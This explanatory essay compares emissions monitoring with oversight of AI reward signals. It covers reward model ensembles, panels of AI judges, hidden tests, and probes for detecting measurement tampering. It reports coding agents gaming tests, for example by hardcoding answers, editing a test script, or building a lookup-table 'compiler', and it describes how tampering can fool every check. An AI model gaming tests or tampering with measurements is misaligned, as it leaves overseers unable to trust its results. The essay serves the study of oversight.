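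The general theorem assumes that the number of states is finite and that the learner can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time. Some states may be known to be safe, meaning that everything observed from them is correct. At most q of the remaining states are corrupt, and observations from all the others are correct too, though some may be blank. If every state's reward is observable either from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states, some strategy learns all the true rewards in a finite expected time.

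If there are more than 2q observers and at most q of them are corrupt, the correct observations always form a majority. The same arithmetic applies in sensor fusion, where three sensors can tolerate one forgery and five can tolerate two. The theorem assumes that honest observations are exactly right and therefore identical. Emission estimates are never exact, so a regulator would have to compare ranges, as Marzullo does.

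In emissions monitoring, the plant reports its own emissions using an instrument on site, where a manager who wants a low reading can tamper with it. A satellite observes the plant from a position the plant does not control. The learner in the theorem corresponds to the regulator, who wants to know the true emissions, rather than to the plant, which may want to hide them.

The analogy also assumes that corruption depends on where an observation is made, not on what is being observed. A plant that unplugs its own sampling tube fits this assumption well, because the satellite's view is unaffected. The assumption fails when a company replaces an open flare with an enclosed combustor, because every satellite that detects flames will miss the combustor, and adding more of those satellites does not help.

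### Where the cap comes from

These guarantees all assume a cap on the share of corrupt sources. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) explains that a learner can recover the true reward by taking the median of its observations if fewer than half are corrupt and the honest ones contain no noise. *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) considers learners that share information with neighbours, and assumes that fewer than half of each learner's neighbours are hostile. These results show what an overseer can do if the cap holds, but they are not evidence that it does.

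Park and colleagues give reasons to think an attacker could not capture every sensor in a vehicle. Some sensors are built into parts such as wheels, where the vehicle's own diagnostics could detect tampering. Hacking a sensor also takes effort and detailed knowledge of how that sensor works. This is a good argument when each sensor requires a separate attack, because capturing five then takes much more work than capturing one.

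The number of signals is a poor reason to trust them when a single action can corrupt them all. Marzullo's method requires sensors that fail independently, which he acknowledges may be difficult to construct. In China's national network, one firm typically ran all of a city's monitoring stations, so a city that won over the firm could influence every station, however many there were.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses the case where an AI system can influence all of its feedback. In the paper's method, the system chooses two actions independently, using the same probabilities. It carries out one and receives a supervisor's score for the other.

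Suppose the supervisor would score honest work 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to any score given at that step. In ordinary training, tampering scores 10 and work scores 1, so the system learns to tamper. If the action to be scored is instead chosen independently of the action taken, a system that tampers half the time adds an average of 5 to the score of either action. Work then averages 6 and tampering 5, so training favours work even though every score may be corrupt.

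This protection works only if tampering adds the same amount to every score. If the system could add 10 only when the supervisor was scoring tampering, tampering would average 5 and work would stay at 1. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption break their assumption. If tampering replaced every score with the same number, no training method could recover the lost information.

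### Counting points of control

An overseer should count separate points of control before counting channels. A point of control is a person, organisation or system that can corrupt every channel that depends on it. A plant's stack readings, fuel records and maintenance logs are three channels, but they have one point of control if the plant's managers can alter all of them. The same is true of an AI system's test results, activity logs and error reports if they are all stored on a computer the system can edit.

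The choice of what to count can reverse the verdict. In the earlier example, the plant forged C, D and E at 50–70, while A and B honestly reported 90–110 and 95–115. Suppose that C, D and E are the plant's own instruments, A belongs to a university and B is a satellite. The regulator could treat the plant's three ranges as one and allow for one corrupt point of control out of three:

| What the regulator counts | Corrupt sources allowed for | Fusion interval | Identified as wrong |
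|---|---|---|---|
| Five channels | 2 | 50–70 | The university and the satellite |
| Three points of control | 1 | 95–110 | The plant |

The readings are identical in both rows. The plant controls three of the five channels, so it outvotes the two honest observers if the regulator counts channels. If the regulator counts points of control instead, the plant's three channels count as one and the honest observers win two to one.

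Grouping instruments by who controls them reduces the number of errors the regulator can tolerate when everyone is honest. Five instruments with unrelated faults can tolerate two errors, but three groups can tolerate only one. The regulator may therefore want to treat all five separately when looking for broken equipment, and group them by controller when it suspects forgery.

Grouping also requires the regulator to know who controls each signal, which a polluter may try to hide. The Songting steel mill allegedly did this by paying an outside technician to keep quiet. A national government can also control air monitors, reporting rules and publicly funded satellites, even if different agencies run them.

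The number of corrupt points of control is still an assumption, but regulators can investigate it by checking who owns a monitoring firm, who pays it and who has the keys to its stations.

### One measurement that is known to be honest

The other route in Everitt and colleagues' theorem does not need a majority. If an overseer can observe a state from even one place known to be safe, the number of corrupt observers elsewhere does not matter. One trustworthy inspector with a reliable instrument could therefore be more useful than several monitors whose independence is in doubt.

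Inspections are expensive, so an overseer usually has to ration them. *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) models this by limiting both how many times learners can obtain a guaranteed clean reward and the total amount by which an adversary can alter the other rewards. The second limit applies to total corruption instead of the number of corrupt channels, but it is still an assumption.

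*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) shows how one verified result can reveal whether reports are forged. In a game with two buttons, one is worth a point and the other is worth nothing, and a scorekeeper reports the results. After four rounds, the reports reverse. Either the buttons have swapped values or the scorekeeper has started lying, and more reports would not show which. The true result of one later round would, because under the rules a scorekeeper who starts lying lies in every later round.

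Polluters don't follow such a rule. A station that someone sabotages on some days, as in Linfen, may be accurate on others, and an inspection then would find nothing wrong. A verified reading is therefore good evidence about that day but weaker evidence about the rest of the year.

The overseer also has to interpret the evidence correctly. When Nik Khah gave the verified result to Qwen2.5-72B, a language model, the model caught the lying scorekeeper every time. But it called an honest scorekeeper a liar 38% of the time when nothing had changed and the verified result matched the report. The model is old and had to answer with a single letter, without writing out its reasoning, so newer models that can reason first may do much better.

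## Do several reward signals stop AI systems from gaming them?

Adding reward signals usually makes gaming harder, but so far it has stopped gaming only in simplified experiments. The mathematical guarantees assume that most signals are accurate or that their errors are unrelated, but in tests on AI systems, the signals were often wrong at the same time.

### Groups of reward models

A program can check whether code passes a test, but not whether an answer is helpful. For tasks like this, developers train a reward model, which is an AI model that predicts human approval. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers adjust the reward model's scores to fit their choices, using this equation:

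P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, people should prefer each answer half the time. If A leads by 2 points, they should prefer it 88% of the time. The developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly.

The reward model only approximates human approval. As training continues, the language model's answers keep scoring higher, but after a while their real quality often starts to fall, because training has begun to reinforce answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

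A group of reward models, called an ensemble, should help if its members overrate different answers. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores of five reward models: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean. The table applies these methods to invented scores, with a penalty of half the variance.

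| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Bad, but one reward model overrates it | 5, 5, 5, 5, 15 | 7 | 5 | −1 |
| Bad, but all five overrate it | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the good one. The two more cautious methods correct this, but no method corrects the third row, because the reward models agree there.

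Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of human judgement as their measure of true quality, because asking people to rate every answer would have cost too much. The larger model labelled the data on which they trained the smaller reward models, and later graded the language model's answers. In some runs they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, because human raters disagree at about that rate.

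In one test, the language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and the ensemble picked the one with the best combined score. The two cautious methods showed no overoptimisation and improved final quality by up to about 30% compared with a single reward model, or about 75% when some of the data were mislabelled. Averaging the scores worked well with clean data but led to overoptimisation with mislabelled data.

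Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The cautious methods reduced it, but eliminated it only when the researchers also applied a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, and the answers were noticeably worse.

These results may be too optimistic about real human judgement. The mislabelling was random, whereas people can make the same mistake repeatedly, for instance by preferring longer answers. Every reward model trained on their choices could then learn the same preference.

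Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models did not eliminate reward hacking. They used human preference data for two of their three tasks. For each model size, they pretrained five language models from scratch on general text, varying only the random seed, which set the starting values and the sample of text. For each task, they then made five reward models from each language model, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 per task and model size.

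The 25 reward models performed almost identically on ordinary test data. The largest ones predicted which summaries people preferred with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Their disagreement grew as a language model was trained against one of them. Similar accuracy on ordinary data therefore poorly predicted how the reward models would behave once training began to exploit their errors.

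Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same answers. Ensembles from different runs therefore worked better than ensembles from one run, although both outperformed single reward models. The runs differed only in their random seed, so pretraining on different text might help further, but they did not test this.

The surviving errors were the ones every member shared. When the researchers rewarded summaries for factual accuracy, the language model made them too short, perhaps because a short summary makes few claims that could be wrong. When they rewarded overall quality, the summaries became too long. An assistant trained to be helpful overused formulaic layouts. These are real examples of the third row in the table.

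Shared pretraining can also weaken a held-out check, a measurement that developers use to audit a system but never to train or reward it. In a 2022 experiment, Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of their preference data. They used one to train a language model and the other to check it. The two scores diverged as training continued, which suggested reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both reward models had the same pretraining data, so the gap may have understated the reward hacking.

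*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training against an ensemble of n unbiased reward models approaches the best achievable result, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so using four times as many models would halve the shortfall. But if the models share a bias, adding more of them cannot remove it.

Because pretraining is expensive, developers have an incentive to use the less diverse kind of ensemble. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes cheaper designs, in which several small scoring components share one large model or developers average the parameters of several reward models to make one. These designs can still help, but their members have the same pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to be a source of shared errors.

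Disagreement within an ensemble may also be a poor guide to where its members are wrong. In 2022, Gleave and Irving used disagreement to choose which examples people should label next. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), this worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected this was because all the members shared a pretrained model.

### Panels of AI judges

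Developers can also use general-purpose language models to grade answers according to written instructions, then take a vote. The judges can come from different companies, so their errors may differ more than those of reward models built in one laboratory.

Overall agreement between judges doesn't show whether they make the same errors. Two judges that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 80% of questions, even if they never make the same error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. The study covered more than 350 models. On some benchmarks, models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong, according to the summary in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026).

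If two models each chose a wrong answer at random on a question with four options, they would agree a third of the time. Not all agreement above that rate reflects similar training, since some wrong answers are nearly right and would tempt almost anyone. Goel and colleagues (2025) use a measure that also counts agreement on right answers and includes the probability each model assigns to each option, so it gives more information when developers publish those probabilities. They also found correlated errors between models from different companies.

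Errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base design, and also between more accurate models. A developer who picks the most accurate judges may therefore get judges whose remaining errors are unusually similar.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that the errors of their ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so the panel provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The formula for the effective number of emissions estimates gives the same result (10/(1 + 9 × 0.21)). At that correlation, even a panel of a thousand would provide less information than five independent judges.

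Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons between AI systems, one system was significantly better only when the analysis treated the judges as independent instead of allowing for their shared errors. They recommend testing the judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers to measure their accuracy and identify the mistakes they share. Environmental researchers similarly test satellites by releasing a known amount of methane.

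A panel can be worse than its best member. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time, and two others are right 70% of the time and always make the same mistakes. The pair decides every vote, so the panel is right only 70% of the time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that its best single judge outperformed the panel, while a 2024 study found that panels of smaller, varied models beat one large judge. These findings can both be true, because the result depends on how different the members are and how good the best one is.

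Judges of different types may still make similar errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", which grade faster and more cheaply. Errors were correlated across the two types, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. A second decision model, from another company and with a different underlying model, showed correlated errors on six of seven sets of graded scores.

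The study could not identify the cause of the judges' shared errors. All the judges may have applied the grading instructions too literally, learned similar habits from their training data, or been biased against top marks. Some apparent errors may also reflect disagreement among the human graders. If the human grade is wrong, two judges that agree against it are both right, and a study that treats the grade as correct will overestimate their shared error.

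These experiments measured mistakes on answers that nobody had optimised to fool the panel. Training a model against the panel would be a harder test, because answers that deceive every judge would earn the highest reward. A figure such as 3.5 effective judges could therefore overstate how well a panel protects against gaming during training.

### Hidden tests and other evidence

Reward signals that rely on different kinds of evidence may fail in different cases. For code, developers can keep some tests hidden from the AI system, watch for changes to the test files, or have a judge read the program. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compares all three methods.

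The researchers gave 154 hard programming problems to OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, three AI coding agents that can write, run and edit files by themselves. They withheld 30% of the original tests for each problem, up to ten, and let the agents read and edit the rest. They treated a program as suspicious if it passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. People then reviewed the cases that any method had flagged.

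The researchers' breakdown implies 14 confirmed reward hacks in 462 attempts. In 13, the agent hardcoded answers, meaning that its program recognised particular tests or read the expected answers from the test file. In the other, Gemini changed the test script.

| Method | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | 7 of 14 hacks | 4 that passed every test, 3 that failed visible tests | 4 honest programs |
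| Watching the test files | The 1 edited test script | All 13 hardcoded programs | Several files that Gemini deleted after its program had passed |
| GPT-5 as judge | 10 of 12 hacks by Codex and Claude Code | 2 | 3 |

Hidden tests missed half the reward hacks. In some cases the agent had hardcoded only a few answers, so its program still failed the visible tests and the researchers' rule did not flag it. Other programs passed every test, including the one Gemini submitted after changing the test script. That program was correct, so the outcome alone can't always show what an agent did to the measurement.

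The judge performed best, but it was given only the problem and the final program, not the tests. Both of its misses involved a problem with a faulty test, where an agent had written code to produce the wrong answer needed to pass. Without the test, this looked like an honest mistake. The judge also could not have detected a change to the test script, which was the only thing that watching the files could reveal.

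This is decent evidence that different methods can catch gaming that the others miss, but the sample is small. Gabor and colleagues scored the judges on only 12 confirmed hacks, so differences between the best judges mean little. They also reviewed only some of the programs that no method had flagged. If all three methods tended to miss the same sort of gaming, the researchers would probably have missed it too.

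The hacks were concentrated in problems with faulty tests. Agents hacked a third of their attempts at the nine problems whose tests rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's own rules, compared with about 1% of attempts at the other 145. Some of the faulty tests were almost impossible to pass honestly, so correcting the original tests might have prevented more hacking than any of the detection methods.

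Other shortcuts were harder to classify. Claude Code often wrote programs that worked on small inputs and guessed on large ones, for example by always printing zero. The researchers called these heuristic solutions and did not count them as reward hacks. Three of these solutions passed every test, including the hidden ones. The hidden tests were a random sample of the original set, so, like the visible tests, too few of them covered the difficult inputs.

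Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, made their hidden tests deliberately different. Their benchmark has 30 large programming tasks, from a simple file reader to an operating system. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features that the instructions already require. The gap is:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

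All the coding agents tested passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between Claude Code's visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 percentage points under three ways of organising its work. Gaps were usually larger on larger tasks. For every tenfold increase in the length of a model solution, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

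The most blatant case involved a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers there. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Because the search procedure used only the visible score, it discarded the real compiler and kept the table.

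Most gaps had a less suspicious cause. In a database task, one program handled each command correctly on its own but could not combine them, so it passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues define the whole gap as reward hacking, but they say deliberate exploits were rare. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if many failures came from a lack of skill. As with emissions, the size of a gap is not enough to identify its cause.

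The researchers also tried adding tests of combined features to the visible set. This reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but the gap grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. Better visible tests seem to help when the agent can do the task but has not been rewarded for doing all of it.

Gabor and colleagues found that hidden tests added little to a good judge, while Zhao and colleagues found that hidden tests exposed large failures. The results probably differ because the studies used different tests. Hiding a random sample of tests can expose a program that has memorised the visible answers, but it cannot expose a weakness shared by the whole set. An overseer also needs hidden tests that check something the visible tests do not cover.

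Judges may also do worse on more varied cases. Zhao and colleagues cite TRACE, a 2026 benchmark with 517 records of agents' work and 54 types of reward hack. GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the hacks, although it was newer than the judge that did well on the contest problems. Contest programs are short, and cheating is often visible in their code.

Giving a judge several kinds of evidence is sensible. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Two AI judges received each agent's final code, a record of the files it had read and changed, and its recalculated scores on public and hidden data. They classified between 21% and 76% of runs as reward hacking, depending on the agent. These rates measure how often agents took a planted shortcut, so they are not estimates for ordinary work. They could also be wrong if both judges make the same mistakes.

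### When every measurement looks good

All of these methods work best when at least one signal looks wrong. The hardest case for an overseer is when the AI system has made every measurement look good. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets for testing whether an AI model's internal workings can reveal this tampering.

Each example describes a series of actions and has several yes-or-no measurements of the same outcome. In the trusted data, the actions are simple enough for people to rule out tampering, so the measurements are correct. The untrusted data contain actions that are harder to understand, and the overseer does not know which measurements to believe. The researchers know the true outcome in every case but use it only to score the detection methods.

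An example in which all the measurements are positive is a real positive if the outcome is good and a fake positive if the outcome is bad. The overseer has to tell the two apart without having seen a confirmed fake.

One dataset consists of short programs about a diamond in a vault. The vault is a Python list, and a "protector" and a "robber" each run code that can alter it. Three measurements check whether the diamond is still there: the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether a printed description of the contents includes the word "Diamond".

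In the simplest real positive, nobody does anything and all three checks pass. In the simplest negative, the robber removes the diamond and all three fail. In one fake positive, the protector's code adds a rock as hard as a diamond, then rewrites the shine check and the printed description so that they always give the result a diamond would give. The robber takes the diamond, and all three checks still pass. A fourth check of hardness would also pass, because the rock is that hard.

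The dataset has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted examples for training. Of the untrusted examples, 40% are real positives and 10% are fake positives, so an overseer who believed the measurements whenever they were all positive would be wrong one time in five. In another 15%, the measurements disagree.

### Looking inside the model

Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements from the description of the actions. To predict that a check will pass after someone has rewritten it, a model may need to represent internally that the diamond is gone and that the check no longer works. The researchers then looked for this information with a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal values as input.

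They tried several ways of training a detector without any confirmed fakes:

- Two simple baselines trained the whole model, either on the trusted data alone or on all the measurements as if they were correct.
- Probing for evidence of tampering trained a probe to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones in which the measurements disagreed. The researchers then used it on examples in which all the measurements were positive.
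- Dirtiness probing trained a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted positives, in the hope that fakes would look the least like trusted examples.
- Probing after concept erasure removed the information that most directly showed whether all the measurements were positive. It then trained a probe on the trusted data, in the hope that the probe would rely on the true outcome instead.
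- Exclusion fine-tuning left out the untrusted examples with all-positive measurements when training the model's combined prediction, so that the fakes could not teach it to treat tampering as success.

The second method relies on failed attempts at tampering. If a robber fools two checks but not the third, the disagreement is a sign of tampering, and the model's internal values may contain a pattern that also appears when a robber fools all three. Something similar might work for air monitors. In Xi'an, untouched stations nearby helped expose the blocked samplers. Inspectors could study the maintenance records from such a case, then look for similar records in a city where every station agreed.

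The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random real positive above a random fake one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For an upper bound, they trained a probe on the true outcomes, which a real overseer would not have. The table also gives the model's score at predicting individual measurements, on the same scale.

| Dataset | True outcome | Measurements | Predicting measurements | Detecting fakes |
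|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is still there | Shine, hardness, description | 0.97 | Four methods beat the baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story meets its profit target | Bank website, call to the bank, transactions | 0.92 | Probing for evidence of tampering did best, but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | A text meets a stated condition | Three features of a rewritten version | 0.84 | Probing for evidence of tampering beat the baselines, but fell well short of the ceiling |
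| Function correctness | A program is correct | Five to ten tests | 0.77 | No method clearly improved on the baselines |

The diamond results were the most encouraging, though Roger and colleagues describe them as close to the ceiling in one place and not close in another. Two methods, probing for evidence of tampering and dirtiness probing, stayed accurate whether fakes were rare or common. Probing after concept erasure overtook both when fakes made up a large share of the positives.

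On the stories, some detectors trained only on trusted data did worse than guessing. Whatever they had learned to associate with success was more common in the fakes. This is a serious problem for an overseer, who would have no true outcomes to check the detector against.

The detectors did worst on function correctness, the dataset that most resembles a problem developers already face. That counts against relying on them now, but their poor performance has at least two possible explanations. The model predicted the test results poorly, so it may not have contained the information the probes were meant to detect. The dataset also lacks cases in which a failed attempt at tampering leaves strong evidence, which the most successful method needs.

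All four datasets are artificial, and the language models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers wrote or generated the tampering in advance rather than training an AI system to evade the detector, so the results do not show how well the methods would work against a system that had learned to evade it. Such a system might also leave developers few failed attempts to learn from, and they would then have to produce examples of tampering themselves.

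### Are there enough good measurements?

Even a perfect tampering detector would need measurements that are reliable when nobody interferes with them. One objection to this line of research is that such measurements may not exist for the most important tasks. Several checks can establish whether a diamond is in a vault, but it is much less clear what an overseer should measure to tell whether a long-term economic policy or a new scientific theory is sound.

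The researchers argue that many useful tasks have concrete results that overseers can measure easily and soon. Their example is an AI system that runs a power plant. It might hack the electricity meters, or buy electricity and resell it instead of generating any, but fuel use, output and payments all leave evidence. They also suggest having an AI model predict many different measurements before anyone carries out a plan, so that a person can look for inconsistencies.

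This answer is reasonable for power plants, and emissions are similar because the amount of gas released is a physical fact that several instruments can estimate. The answer is weaker for work whose value takes years to appear. The researchers accept that if people can recognise good research only once it has solved the whole problem, an AI system could do poor research without tampering with anything, and none of the measurements would reveal it.

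## Should the second signal set rewards, trigger penalties or only serve as a check?

An overseer with a second signal can add it to the score, penalise disagreement between the two signals, or use it only as a check. Penalties can work well on polluters if an independent party takes the second measurement. With AI systems, there is a strong case for keeping at least one signal out of training, because a model can learn to defeat a signal that affects its reward.

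### Adding it to the score

The best argument for adding the signal comes from economics. In 1979 Bengt Holmström studied how an employer should pay a worker whose effort it cannot see. Pay depends on a result x, and the employer also sees a second signal y. Holmström's informativeness result is that the best contract ignores y only if x already contains everything that the two signals reveal about effort:

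f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x; a)

Here a is effort, and f is the probability of seeing x and y together at that effort. If f splits into these two parts, effort affects the probability only through x, and y adds no information about effort beyond what x provides. Otherwise the best contract uses y, even if y is very noisy.

A signal can be useful without measuring effort. A regulator should take wind speed into account because it helps to interpret an ambient monitor's reading, even though it doesn't indicate how hard a plant tried to cut its emissions. Extra signals with independent errors also make an honest plant's score depend less on luck.

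In Holmström's model, however, the worker can affect y only by choosing how hard to work. Real companies can often change y in other ways, and they have a reason to once it affects their income. In 1991 Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that strong incentives for measured work can also draw effort away from work that nobody measures, and that weaker incentives may then be better.

Whether adding a signal helps therefore depends on how cheaply the polluter can game each part of the score. Suppose a regulator taxes a plant on a weighted average of its reported emissions and a satellite estimate. Cutting emissions costs the plant $100 a tonne and lowers both figures. Understating emissions in the report costs $30 a tonne.

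If the score depends only on the plant's report, understating emissions is cheaper than cutting them. If the report and the satellite estimate each count for half, the plant has to understate its emissions by two tonnes to lower the score by one. That costs $60, which is still cheaper than cutting a tonne. If the report counts for only a quarter, lowering the score by one tonne this way costs $120, and the plant does better to cut its emissions, provided that gaming the satellite estimate costs more than $75 a tonne.

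For honest work to be cheaper, every signal has to satisfy this condition:

k > w × c

k is the cost of gaming the signal by one tonne, w is its weight in the score, and c is the cost of a real one-tonne cut. Because the weights add up to 1, suitable weights exist only if the gaming costs of all the signals add up to more than c. A second signal that is almost free to game therefore achieves almost nothing. The condition also favours putting most of the weight on the signal that is hardest to game, even if a plant's own stack monitor is more precise.

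An AI developer has to make the same calculation with less information. There is no set figure for how hard each way of gaming a test or a judge is, and training may find an easy one that the developer never considered.

### Penalising disagreement

A penalty for disagreement between a plant's report and an independent measurement targets false reporting instead of pollution. A plant that truthfully reports high emissions avoids the penalty, so it has a reason to report what the independent instrument is likely to find. A combined score doesn't give truthful reports of high emissions this advantage.

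Cheating does not pay if:

p × F > g

p is the chance of detection, F is the penalty and g is the gain from cheating. Suppose a plant saves $200,000 a year by leaving its scrubber off and reporting as if it were running. If the regulator catches 10% of such plants each year, the fine has to exceed $2 million. If satellite data raise the chance to 50%, a fine just above $400,000 is enough.

The regulator will also accuse some honest plants by mistake. If q is the chance of a false alarm, an honest plant expects to pay q × F, so cheating increases the expected fine by only (p − q) × F. The condition becomes:

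(p − q) × F > g

The table applies this to 1,000 plants, 50 of which cheat. The detection rates are invented, but they show what a regulator gives up by lowering or raising the gap that triggers a fine.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching a cheat (p) | 50% | 40% |
| Chance of accusing an honest plant (q) | 10% | 2% |
| Cheats accused | 25 | 20 |
| Honest plants accused | 95 | 19 |
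| Smallest fine that deters | $500,000 | $526,000 |
| Average cost to each honest plant | $50,000 | $10,500 |

With the low threshold, almost four-fifths of the accused plants are honest. The high threshold catches slightly fewer cheats and needs a slightly larger fine, but it reduces the cost to honest plants by about four-fifths. Investigating each gap before fining a plant could reduce that cost further, since inspectors would clear many honest plants.

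Penalties for disagreement work badly if the check is biased. With the faulty chemistry correction described earlier, fines would push even honest plants to under-report their nitrogen oxides by about 30%. Penalties also give polluters a reason to influence the check, as some Chinese cities seem to have done by giving contracts to the firms that ran their air monitors.

### Re-checking auditors in Gujarat

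The best experiment on penalising disagreement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many heavily polluting factories must submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors measure pollutants in the factory's wastewater and boiler smoke. The factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat.

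Under the ordinary system, 7% of auditors' readings for particles in boiler smoke were above the legal limit, but when independent teams measured the same smoke, 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the independent ones. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although the researchers estimated that a proper one would cost a typical textile plant about 40,000. Some auditors had probably not taken the measurements.

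Auditors arranged their visits in advance, while the independent teams arrived unannounced, so some plants may have run more cleanly on audit days. That could explain part of the difference, but it doesn't explain well why so many readings fell just below the limit.

The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
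- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

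Under the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new system, so the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms joining the programme.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

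The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on reporting. A few plants under the ordinary system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of all readings reduces the estimated effect to 0.11 standard deviations, which is only borderline significant. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap because those plants had records of violations and their other samples were also very dirty.

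The researchers introduced the four changes together, so it is also unclear which mattered most. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary system. This suggests the pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. The changes may also depend on each other. A plant that can dismiss its auditor can undermine an accuracy bonus by hiring someone lenient, and an auditor with a fixed fee but no re-checks could collect the fee without measuring anything.

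The colleges' readings affected the auditors' pay but did not directly affect the plants' penalties. The plants had reason to care because the regulator received the audit reports and could punish plants severely. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about one in ten of them.

### Keeping it as a check

If the second signal serves only as a check, it creates no direct incentive, but there is also less to gain by distorting it because it doesn't affect a plant's tax or a model's reward. Its agreement with the main signal therefore remains better evidence that the main signal is accurate. The overseer can also find out why the two signals disagree before punishing anyone.

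The main weakness of a check is that people may ignore it. The UN Environment Programme's Methane Alert and Response System uses satellite data to notify governments and companies of large methane plumes. *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the system had issued more than 5,000 alerts by July 2026 and that only 13% received any response. That is barely higher than the 12% reported in *Super warming methane gas is being tackled too slowly, UN says* (The Financial Express, October 2025), which was up from 1% a year earlier.

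Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the UN had confirmed that operators had dealt with 46 major methane sources in 13 countries, including five sources since June. Those five accounted for 125,000 tonnes of methane, about a thousandth of the IEA's estimate of annual methane emissions from fossil fuel operations. Individual repairs can still be very worthwhile. One alert led to the repair of a decades-old leak in Algeria.

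Comparing 46 repairs with 5,000 alerts makes the response look worse than it is, because many alerts concern the same site. Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues (2026), in *Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System*, count more than 1,500 separate oil and gas sources, and 46 would be about 3% of them. They add that most of the plumes explained to them came from short releases that the authorities had permitted, so there may have been no leak to repair. Some repairs also take months or years. But these explanations come from the governments and companies concerned, and those that replied may not be typical.

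Differences between countries suggest that the response depends heavily on what happens after an alert. Energy Connects' *Polluters Are Starting to Heed to UN Methane Warnings* reports that Yemen, Argentina and Oman have answered all or nearly all of their alerts, while other countries monitored by the same system rarely reply. The IEA's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System* advises governments to give officials clear legal power to make operators respond, explain the release and fix it. It proposes completing the process within 30 days for the most urgent cases and 90 days for the least urgent.

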